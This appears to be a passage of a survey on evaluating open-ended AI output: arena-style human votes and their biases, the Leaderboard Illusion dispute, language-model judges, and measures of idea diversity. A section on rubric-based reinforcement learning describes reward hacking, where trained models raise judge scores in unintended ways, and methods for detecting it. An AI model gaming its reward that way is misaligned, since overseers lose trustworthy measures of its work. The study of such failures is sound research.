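Pairwise votes separated the systems much less in a study of advertising. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare the output of 16 models. The volunteers came through seven trade bodies and made 11,012 comparisons, covering 100 brands. For each brand, the models wrote insights of under ten words, campaign ideas of under 50 words, and "wild ideas", also under 50 words, meant to provoke discussion.

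Bhat and colleagues showed participants two anonymous responses in random order. Participants could choose one, say the two were too similar, or skip the pair if they were unsure. They had no rubric, so each person applied their own sense of what was creative, as judges do in the Consensual Assessment Technique.

The top model, DeepSeek Chat, had a θ of 0.18, and the bottom one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had −0.27. The difference of 0.45, or 78 points on the Elo scale, means that the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. In Ideation Arena, the top system would beat the bottom one about 97% of the time.

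Short outputs may explain part of the contrast, since a weak model has less room to go wrong in ten words than in a full research proposal. Differences in taste could also contribute. If half the voters always preferred one model and the other half always preferred another, the Bradley–Terry model would give the two equal scores, just as it would if everyone had voted at random. A small gap can therefore mean that the models are equally good or that people want different things from them.

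The top-ranked model changed with the task and the country. DeepSeek Chat led on campaign ideas, GPT-4o on insights and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on wild ideas. Voters in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while those in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. Bhat and colleagues warn that these rankings may be unstable. Each model had about 1,400 comparisons, roughly 460 for each type of task. With 460 votes, a model whose true win rate is 50% can score about 4.6 points higher or lower by chance, and most win rates were between 45% and 55%.

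### Conversations on the public Arena

The best-known leaderboard for conversation is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type in a request, get replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better reply or call a draw. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes don't count towards the rankings if the user already knew which models they were comparing. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

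Voters normally wrote the request themselves, so they know what they wanted, while an outside judge would have to guess. But users choose to visit the site, so their requests may differ from other people's, and many cannot tell whether a confident answer is correct.

Arena filters votes before calculating scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena limits repeated requests, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its name. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

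In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It had been turning 10% of these chats into battles partway through, so voters judged replies to a conversation already under way. This is closer to normal use than judging replies to a fresh request. The votes also revealed two biases: voters favoured the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

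Draws are common on the site, and they may depend more on the request than on how evenly matched the models are. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of battles ended in a draw. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the models' scores at that point. When they left the scores unchanged after draws, average accuracy rose by 0.5–3%, depending on the rating method. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely on requests that GPT-4.1 had rated as very easy. The gap between the two models' scores had almost no effect on the chance of a draw. If two models both name the capital of France, for example, the draw is weak evidence that they are equally good at harder requests.

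A few votes can also decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it overtook another version of GPT-4. Removing two votes at random would not normally change the leader, but the result shows that these two models were nearly tied. Rankings from MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions, were much less sensitive to removing votes. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

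### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The log of the odds that A beats B becomes

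θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

where each z measures how much A exceeds B on one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that feature affects the votes. The program estimates the γs along with the models' strengths. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes differences proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) count as nearly equal, but answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

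Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which means that much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them. The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

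Style control estimates how models would rank if all their answers had the same length and formatting. It assumes that these features don't reflect quality, though LMSYS acknowledges that they might. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write a longer and better answer, and the correction would then remove some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to separate the effect of style from that of quality.

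The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published when Arena was called LMArena, extends style control to emoji and emotional tone. With these also controlled for, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

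### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had customised the experimental version of Llama 4 to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. Arena promised to add the version that Meta had released to the public and to revise its rules.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and argued that the problem extended well beyond one model. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest.

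"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025. Each score contains some luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But this does not answer the complaint, because a company that could choose between the two scores would publish the higher one.

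They also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate if the versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score then has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high on average.

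If the versions really differ, the gain can be much larger. Singh and colleagues submitted two different candidates for the same model release, which scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers such selection useful because it helps a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues fear that the company finds the version best at winning Arena votes, which may not be the best for other purposes.

Their evidence for this comes from a training experiment. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a model judge instead of human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard, but it does suggest that Arena data helps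 a model with Arena's kind of requests.

Access to this data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena objected that they had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when it was really 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings it to 38.6%.

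"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can make scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry model can only rank two competitors against each other if a chain of battles links them. If old models are never compared directly with new ones, their relative scores depend on a few models that were compared with both.

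### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its April 30, 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the leaderboard. If a company tested the model privately first, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

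Companies may still test several private versions and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a limit, such as three versions at a time. The only limit in the policy is the system's capacity. New votes after release should remove most of the luck from a score, but they won't correct for a company choosing the version that Arena's voters like most.

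A newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these provisions. It also confirms that Arena gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so the unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues described can continue. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses.

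### Absolute quality and usefulness after the vote

Pairwise votes cannot show whether any of the competitors is good. Adding 200 points to every score leaves every predicted win rate the same. If all 24 systems in Ideation Arena had proposed unworkable research, one of them would still have come first. Scores from different leaderboards also can't be compared directly. In small trials that Chen and colleagues ran with four biologists and four physicists, GPT-5.1 scored 1237.6 for biology and 1375.6 for physics. The difference shows only that it beat its rivals by more in physics, not that its physics ideas were better. Measuring absolute quality requires a fixed standard, such as an idea that experts have already judged good enough to pursue.

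The vote also comes before anyone has used the output. Experts in Ideation Arena chose the idea they would rather invest in, but none had to carry it out. On the public Arena, someone who asks whether to change jobs votes after reading two replies, long before they know how the decision turns out. They may prefer the reply that flatters them.

In June 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents that draws on users' behaviour as well as their votes. It records, for instance, whether users download the files an agent made, object to its work or ask it to try again. A download is better evidence of usefulness than a vote cast straight after reading, but it still happens within the session, and the user may later find that the file doesn't work.

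## Language models as judges of open-ended work

Expert reviews like those in Si and colleagues' study are slow and expensive, but a language model can read one of the study's proposals in seconds. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the April 2026 prices of 21 models, and reading the proposal would cost less than a cent with even the most expensive one. Many researchers therefore use a model judge, a language model that they ask to score or compare outputs. They often call this method "LLM-as-a-judge".

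### Scores, choices and rubrics

The simplest kind of model judge reads one output and scores it. *WildBench* (2024), which tests models on difficult requests from real users, works this way. The judge receives the conversation so far, the new reply and a checklist for that task. It is told to write an analysis first and then give a score from 1 to 10, where 5 or 6 means a fair reply with some problems and 9 or 10 a perfect one. The judge uses the checklist as a guide but is also told to look beyond it.

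A judge can also read two outputs and choose the better one, as voters do on Arena. Researchers should run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, because some models favour whichever output comes first.

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion on a list, and a program adds up the points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 otherwise, then

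score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

As an illustration, suppose a user has a job offer in another city and an ill mother who lives nearby, and asks whether to take the job. A rubric for the reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the mother's care into account | 5 | Yes |
| Asks what the user wants from the move | 3 | No |
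| Suggests asking the employer about remote work or a later start | 2 | Yes |

The reply scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Anyone who disagrees with the score can see which criterion lowered it, which is rarely possible with a single mark out of ten.

Experts write some rubrics. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test that uses conversations about health. Language models draft many others, and *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for improving these drafts. Either way, the writer has to predict what will matter in a reply. The job rubric has no criterion for whether the advice is sensible, so a reply could meet all three criteria, tell the user to resign before the new contract arrives, and score 1.0. The rubric also gives no credit for a useful remark the writer didn't anticipate, such as pointing out that the user seems to have decided already.

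### Changing the style or the substance

A judge should respond to what an idea proposes more than to how well somebody has sold it. To test this, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a benchmark called SciStyleBench. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had the model DeepSeek-V3 help turn each into 15 versions:

- The original text, a paraphrase and a plain version without rhetoric.
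- Five versions that change only the style, by making it wordier, grander, more confident, more insistent on novelty or more focused on applications.
- A "hollow" version that loses its supporting detail but stays persuasive, a "flawed" version with logical weaknesses, and an "enriched" version with more substance.
- Four mixtures, such as a hollow idea in visionary language.

The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues then calculated three measures. In the formulas below, J is the judge's score.

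The Style Bias Index is the average size of the change in score when only the style changes:

SBI = average of |J(restyled version) − J(paraphrase)|

The average covers all ideas and all five scales, and a lower value is better. Ji and colleagues' formula also subtracts the plain version's score from both terms, but the two subtractions cancel.

The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance gets the higher score:

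SRR = share of pairs with J(stronger version) > J(weaker version)

These pairs set the enriched version against the plain one, and the plain one against the hollow and flawed ones.

The Adversarial Win Rate uses pairs in which style and substance conflict:

AWR = share of pairs with J(strong idea, plain wording) > J(weak idea, persuasive wording)

Four general-purpose models averaged 0.566 on SBI, 0.504 on SRR and 0.554 on AWR. Ties count as failures, so the SRR of 0.504 may mean that the judges gave many pairs the same score rather than guessed. When given no background literature, the small Qwen3.5-4B recognised the better substance in 86% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2%. Leaving out Llama raises the averages to 0.62 for SRR and 0.70 for AWR. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026, so a stronger judge may do better.

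A judge that gave every idea a 7 would have a perfect SBI of zero, because its score would never change with the style. But it would be useless, and its SRR and AWR would both be zero, because 7 is never greater than 7. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to review papers, came very close to this. When it received general literature from the idea's field, it had an SBI of only 0.078 but scored zero on both other measures. A researcher who tested only for style bias would have picked it as the best judge.

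Some of the measured style bias is probably legitimate. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185 points on average, and a wordy rewrite may well deserve a lower mark for clarity. The rewriting was also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of the restyled versions and found that about 93% kept the original substance. But feasibility scores also changed, by 0.702 points, even though confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

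These changes can affect which ideas are selected. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in their plain versions and again in each restyled version. On average, restyling replaced 4.6% of the top five ideas and 15.9% of the top 30.

### Giving the judge literature or a note about style

A judge can hardly assess novelty without knowing earlier work, but giving judges related papers had mixed results. In one condition, Ji and colleagues gave the judges titles and abstracts of the 50 papers most relevant to each idea. Averaged over the four general-purpose models, SBI fell from 0.73 without literature to 0.32 with it, but SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44. The papers seem to have made the scores more alike overall, including those of good and bad versions.

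Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate model that reads the idea first and writes a note for the judge. The note names the style, estimates how far it departs from neutral wording and advises the judge, for instance, not to reward elaborate language. They trained this model on 2,000 examples, so that its notes would lead the judge to similar scores as ideal notes would. The averages for the same four judges were:

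| Method | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt asking the judge to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Notes from a large, untrained model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Notes from the trained model | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Asking the judge to watch for style helped very little. Notes from the untrained model made judges overcorrect, so style affected the scores even more than before. The trained model's notes helped judges recognize substance much better but reduced style bias only slightly. The trained model might also do worse with promotional styles that weren't in its training examples, because the test used the same kinds of rewriting as those examples.

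### How often judges match experts

Ji and colleagues knew which version was better because they had made one of them worse. When ideas haven't been altered this way, researchers have to compare the judge's choices with those of experts. Chen and colleagues did this in Ideation Arena Eval, a benchmark that uses the votes from Ideation Arena. They had 14 models judge over 6,000 pairs of proposals that experts had already compared. On overall quality, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts 72.56% of the time, and most of the others scored in the low to mid 60s. Guessing would score 50.57%, with ties counted as half a point.

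On this test, a judge that always picked the majority view would match a single expert's vote only about 68% of the time, because two experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. This estimate ignores ties and assumes that each expert sides with the majority with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.568 when q is about 0.68.

Gemini's 72.56% is above this ceiling, so the two figures can't come from the same kind of comparison. The pairs that two experts read may have been harder than average, or Chen and colleagues may have combined the votes on each pair before checking the judges against them. Either way, the best judge may predict an expert's choice about as well as a second expert would.

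Judges did worst on feasibility, where Gemini reached 64.56% and only two other models passed 60%. Chen and colleagues think judges have trouble spotting ideas that sound plausible but rest on weak methods. Noisy votes may also be part of the reason, because experts agreed least on feasibility, at 53.8%.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) viewed model judges more favourably in *IdeaScientist*. Two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The best three judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average score, which Liu and colleagues consider high enough to use judges as a proxy for experts. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score. A third expert of the same quality would have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average. But with only 50 proposals,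 the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the judges may be as good as a third expert or clearly worse.

### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Models did much worse on Anthropic's benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), which tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It does not measure whether the research would succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

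Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences a researcher still felt strongly confident in after discussion. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the original disagreement to one researcher misreading the proposal.

The final test used 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers would agree with an estimated 77% of these preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, and no other model did clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, chance alone could produce a score from about 40% to 60%, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working through a proposal carefully.

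Two biases made the models less accurate. Swapping the order of the proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was written to answer. The rubric for both researchers and models included an instruction not to focus on that question. When Baig and colleagues hid it, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs.

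The gap between TASTE and Ideation Arena Eval probably has several causes. The weak proposals in Ideation Arena often lacked a worked-out method, which a judge can recognise without much understanding of the field. In TASTE, one model wrote everything, so there were fewer obvious failures. A developer ranking systems may therefore get useful results from a judge that would be little help to a researcher choosing between two competent proposals.

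### Approving weak proposals

Someone with hundreds of generated ideas might want a judge to reject the unsound ones before running any experiments. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on this task. From 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, they selected 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about whether the methods were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the 12 judges, then reduced each paper to a proposal with a hypothesis and planned experiments but no results. They classified 458 proposals as weak and 641 as strong, based on the reviewers' scores.

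The judges approved 91.8% of the strong proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. After Ho and colleagues told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, approval fell to 19.9% for weak proposals and 36.2% for strong ones, and GPT-5.4 approved no proposals.

With the stricter prompt, the judges approved fewer proposals, both weak and strong, but were no better at telling the two apart. Averaging the share of weak proposals they rejected and the share of strong ones they approved gives 58.9% for the standard prompt and 58.2% for the strict one. A judge that always approved or always rejected would score 50%. Some models did better than average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 69.3% with the strict prompt.

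The original reviewers had read complete papers, so their scores may reflect disappointing results that no judge could have foreseen from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers assess 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers considered unsound.

Judges notice blatant errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that didn't fit the hypothesis into 100 strong proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler problems are harder for them to catch. Even ScholarEval, a judge that looks up related research, approved 65.7% of weak proposals at the strictest threshold Ho and colleagues report.

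### Judged novelty

Judges also tend to overrate the novelty of what models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) gave six models the background papers behind published computer science research and asked for five new research questions each time. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared these with the question each published paper had pursued.

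On non-obviousness, both judges put GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' question in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately. When they read the questions side by side, the figure rose to 49.1%, mostly because there were fewer ties. Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one for 50 sets of background papers, without knowing which was which:

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
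|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases, but with the model judges in only 22% to 40%. Part of this gap may come from how the study selected questions. GPT-5.5 had five attempts against one question from the authors, and taking the highest of the five scores favours GPT-5.5. Gemini reconstructed the authors' questions from finished papers, so they may be sharper than the questions the authors started with. Still, a judge with good taste should not have disagreed with both experts this often.

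The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, like small adjustments to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had judges score narrowness directly, from 0 to 3. Gemini gave GPT-5.5's questions an average of 1.35 and the authors' questions 0.47. It could therefore detect the fault, but the original rubric had no criterion for it. Such a criterion is easy to add once an expert has identified the problem. Judges' novelty scores can mislead in other ways too. Jiang's 2026 study *HindSight* found that they correlated negatively with later impact.

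### Consistent judges and panels

A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three existing benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias. An unbiased judge shown every pair in both orders should choose the first position half the time, but Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not reveal this bias, because it affects each repetition in the same way.

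Raw agreement with people can also make judges look better than they are, because some of it occurs by chance. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the best judges agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, a variant of the kappa given earlier that estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each verdict. For judges with about 85% raw agreement, kappa was only about 0.48.

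Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the drop, explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. The rest of the difference probably comes from ties, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 implies agreement on about 65% of all pairs. These judges were good at picking a winner when people saw one, but much worse at recognising when two answers were equally good.

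The results were more encouraging on length bias, a common worry about model judges. For all 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length between two outputs and the verdict was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues used only one prompt for comparisons, so other prompts could still produce a length bias. They recommend correcting agreement for chance, swapping the order of outputs, repeating the judgments at least three times and testing the judge on at least two benchmarks.

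Averaging scores across a panel of judges, whether models or people, can't remove errors that the judges share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three model judges and three people rated legal analyses of human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other more than the people did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Yet each model's scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33. A researcher who took agreement within a panel as evidence of its quality would have judged the models better than the people.

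But the people's average was a poor standard. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect judge would then correlate only about 0.48 with that average, the square root of 0.23. The judges' results are weak, but closer to the best possible than they first appear.

### Judges trained on citations

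Since experts disagree and their time is expensive, some researchers train judges on how the scientific community responds to papers after publication. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Judge, a model that reads two papers, reasons about them using its own criteria and chooses the one it judges better. It is rewarded during training when its choice matches signals such as citation counts. When tested, it matched these signals more often than strong general-purpose models did, and this ability generalized to papers from later years and to fields missing from its training data.

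This is good evidence that a model can learn what researchers will cite. But citations also depend on the size of a field and the fame of the authors, and a widely used dataset can get more of them than a deeper result. The training data also consists of finished, published papers, so a judge trained on it has seen little of what makes a plausible plan fail. SoundnessBench found that other models were poor at recognising such flaws.

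### Training a model against a rubric

Developers also use judges to train the models that produce ideas and conversations. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a request, a judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. After many rounds, the model may learn to raise its score in ways the rubric's writer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. With the job rubric above, for instance, a model could learn to end every reply with "What do you want from this move?", even when the user has just explained it.

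Reward hacking can happen because the judge makes mistakes, such as crediting a reply for a criterion it doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves something out, even if the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of omissions in an experiment on medical questions. A model was trained with a strong judge, and a panel of three leading models then compared its replies with those of the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests. Judges of the same class that didn't use the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. All the judges were models, so these results don't establish which replies a doctor would choose.

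Training can also raise the score a lot while improving the work only slightly. Liu and colleagues trained three parts of a system that generates research proposals: one to find gaps in earlier work, one to devise solutions and one to write the proposal. Each part's training reward rose by about 10 points out of 100. On a separate set of criteria, the complete system's proposals gained only 1.9 points for novelty and 0.4 for quality. In blind comparisons, people chose the trained system's proposals more often than the untrained system's, but the difference could have been due to chance. This may not be reward hacking, because improving each part of a system doesn't always improve its final output by much. But a developer still can't use the training reward to estimate how much the proposals have improved.

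To catch reward hacking early, *Rubric Dropout* uses a second, stronger judge from a different model family to score the same replies every 20 training steps. If the two judges' scores diverge, the model is probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes. Both judges use the same rubric, so this check can miss faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them and test ways of detecting it.

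To reduce the problem, *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its replies to a fixed list. Leaving criteria out can't supply one that was never on the list. *RubricArmor* instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. In the job example, a repair might add a criterion that penalises telling the user to resign before the new contract arrives.

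## Measuring a whole set of ideas

Someone who asks a model for ideas for role-playing games usually gets a list, keeps the best one or two and forgets the rest. She loses only the time it takes to read the weak ideas, so a list with one excellent idea and nine poor ones may be more useful to her than a list of ten decent ones, but an average score would rank it lower.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that when a company looks for new products, the quality of the idea it ends up with depends on the average quality of its ideas, how many it has, how much they vary in quality, and how well it can tell which is best.

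### The best of many

Suppose that the quality of each source's ideas follows a bell curve. Source A has a mean of 6 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5, while source B has a mean of 5.5 and a spread of 1. If the user takes n independent ideas from a source with mean μ and spread σ, the expected quality of the best one is

μ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1.

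| Number of ideas | m(n) | Expected best from A | Expected best from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

A is better for a single idea, but B matches it at about four ideas and leads by 0.7 points at a hundred. An evaluator who compared average marks would always choose A.

The size of B's lead depends on the shape of the curve. Girotra and colleagues used a more flexible family of curves, whose upper tail can be thicker or thinner. The thicker the tail, the more ideas can be added before the gains level off.

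### What duplicates cost

A repeated idea doesn't give the user another chance at a good one. If five of B's ten ideas repeat the other five, B has only five distinct ideas, and the expected score of its best idea falls from 7.0 to 6.7, just below A's.

Language models can repeat themselves far more than this. Of the 4,000 seed ideas that Si and colleagues generated on each topic, only about 200 were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the number of distinct ideas hardly grew. For a source like B, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be expected to score 9.1, but the best of 200 only 8.2.

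Ideas that are similar but not identical cause a milder version of the same problem. Girotra and colleagues argue that two products that meet a similar need in a similar way will probably be about equally good, so a list of near-copies varies little in quality. This is the main reason to measure how varied a list's content is, though that variety is only a proxy for spread in quality.

### Recognising the best idea

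B's advantage disappears if the user can't tell which idea is best. If her judgments have a correlation of r with real quality, and both follow bell curves, the expected quality of the idea she picks is

μ + r × σ × m(n)

With a correlation of r = 0.2, the idea she picks from a hundred would average 6.0 if they came from B and 6.3 if they came from A. B is the better source of a hundred ideas only if the correlation is at least 0.40, and of ten ideas only if it is at least 0.65.

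People may fall well short of that with their own ideas. Girotra and colleagues asked 44 students, in groups of four, to invent products for other students. Each group worked together for 30 minutes on one task. On another, its members worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. The groups then chose their five best ideas, and a panel of 41 business students rated every idea from 1 to 10 for business value.

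Groups whose members started alone produced 28 ideas on average, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout. Their five highest-rated ideas also averaged higher, at 6.03 compared with 5.18. But the five ideas that the groups chose themselves averaged 4.63 when members started alone and 4.77 when they worked together throughout, a difference that could be chance. The averages for all ideas were similar, at 4.79 and 4.52 respectively, so the groups might have done nearly as well by picking at random. The correlation between their rankings and the panel's was less than 0.2. A model could help with the choice, but only if it identifies the best ideas more accurately than these students did.

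The experiment supports the argument about number and selection more than the one about spread. Girotra and colleagues found no reliable difference in spread between the two ways of working.

### Distance between ideas

The cheapest way to measure variety uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the embeddings of two ideas, their cosine similarity is

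(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. A researcher averages this over all pairs in a list, and a lower average means more variety.

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, used this measure on products for college students that would cost less than $50. A heated mug and a study lamp had a similarity of 0.36, while two kits for mending clothes had 0.82. Meincke and colleagues counted anything above 0.8 as the same idea. They describe a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion as almost identical, but the pair scores 0.74 and so counts as two ideas.

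Embeddings also respond to wording, so one idea described in two languages gets a similarity score below 1. Different embedding programs give different scores, so a threshold of 0.8 isn't comparable between studies that use different programs. Meincke and colleagues point out that a nonsensical idea, such as a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart, would make any list more diverse.

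Researchers can use the number of repeats to estimate how many ideas a model has in total, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a pond by marking the ones they catch. If a model draws at random from T equally likely ideas, then N draws produce on average

T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

different ones. With about 1,200 draws and 11.7% repeats, T comes to roughly 4,700, which matches Meincke and colleagues' estimate for their best prompt. In reality, some ideas are much likelier than others. In a separate sample of about 1,200 ideas from many prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper turned up 30 times. Unequal chances make the estimate of T too low, since many rare ideas won't have appeared yet, but they also mean that users keep meeting the hamper.

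### Counting distinct answers

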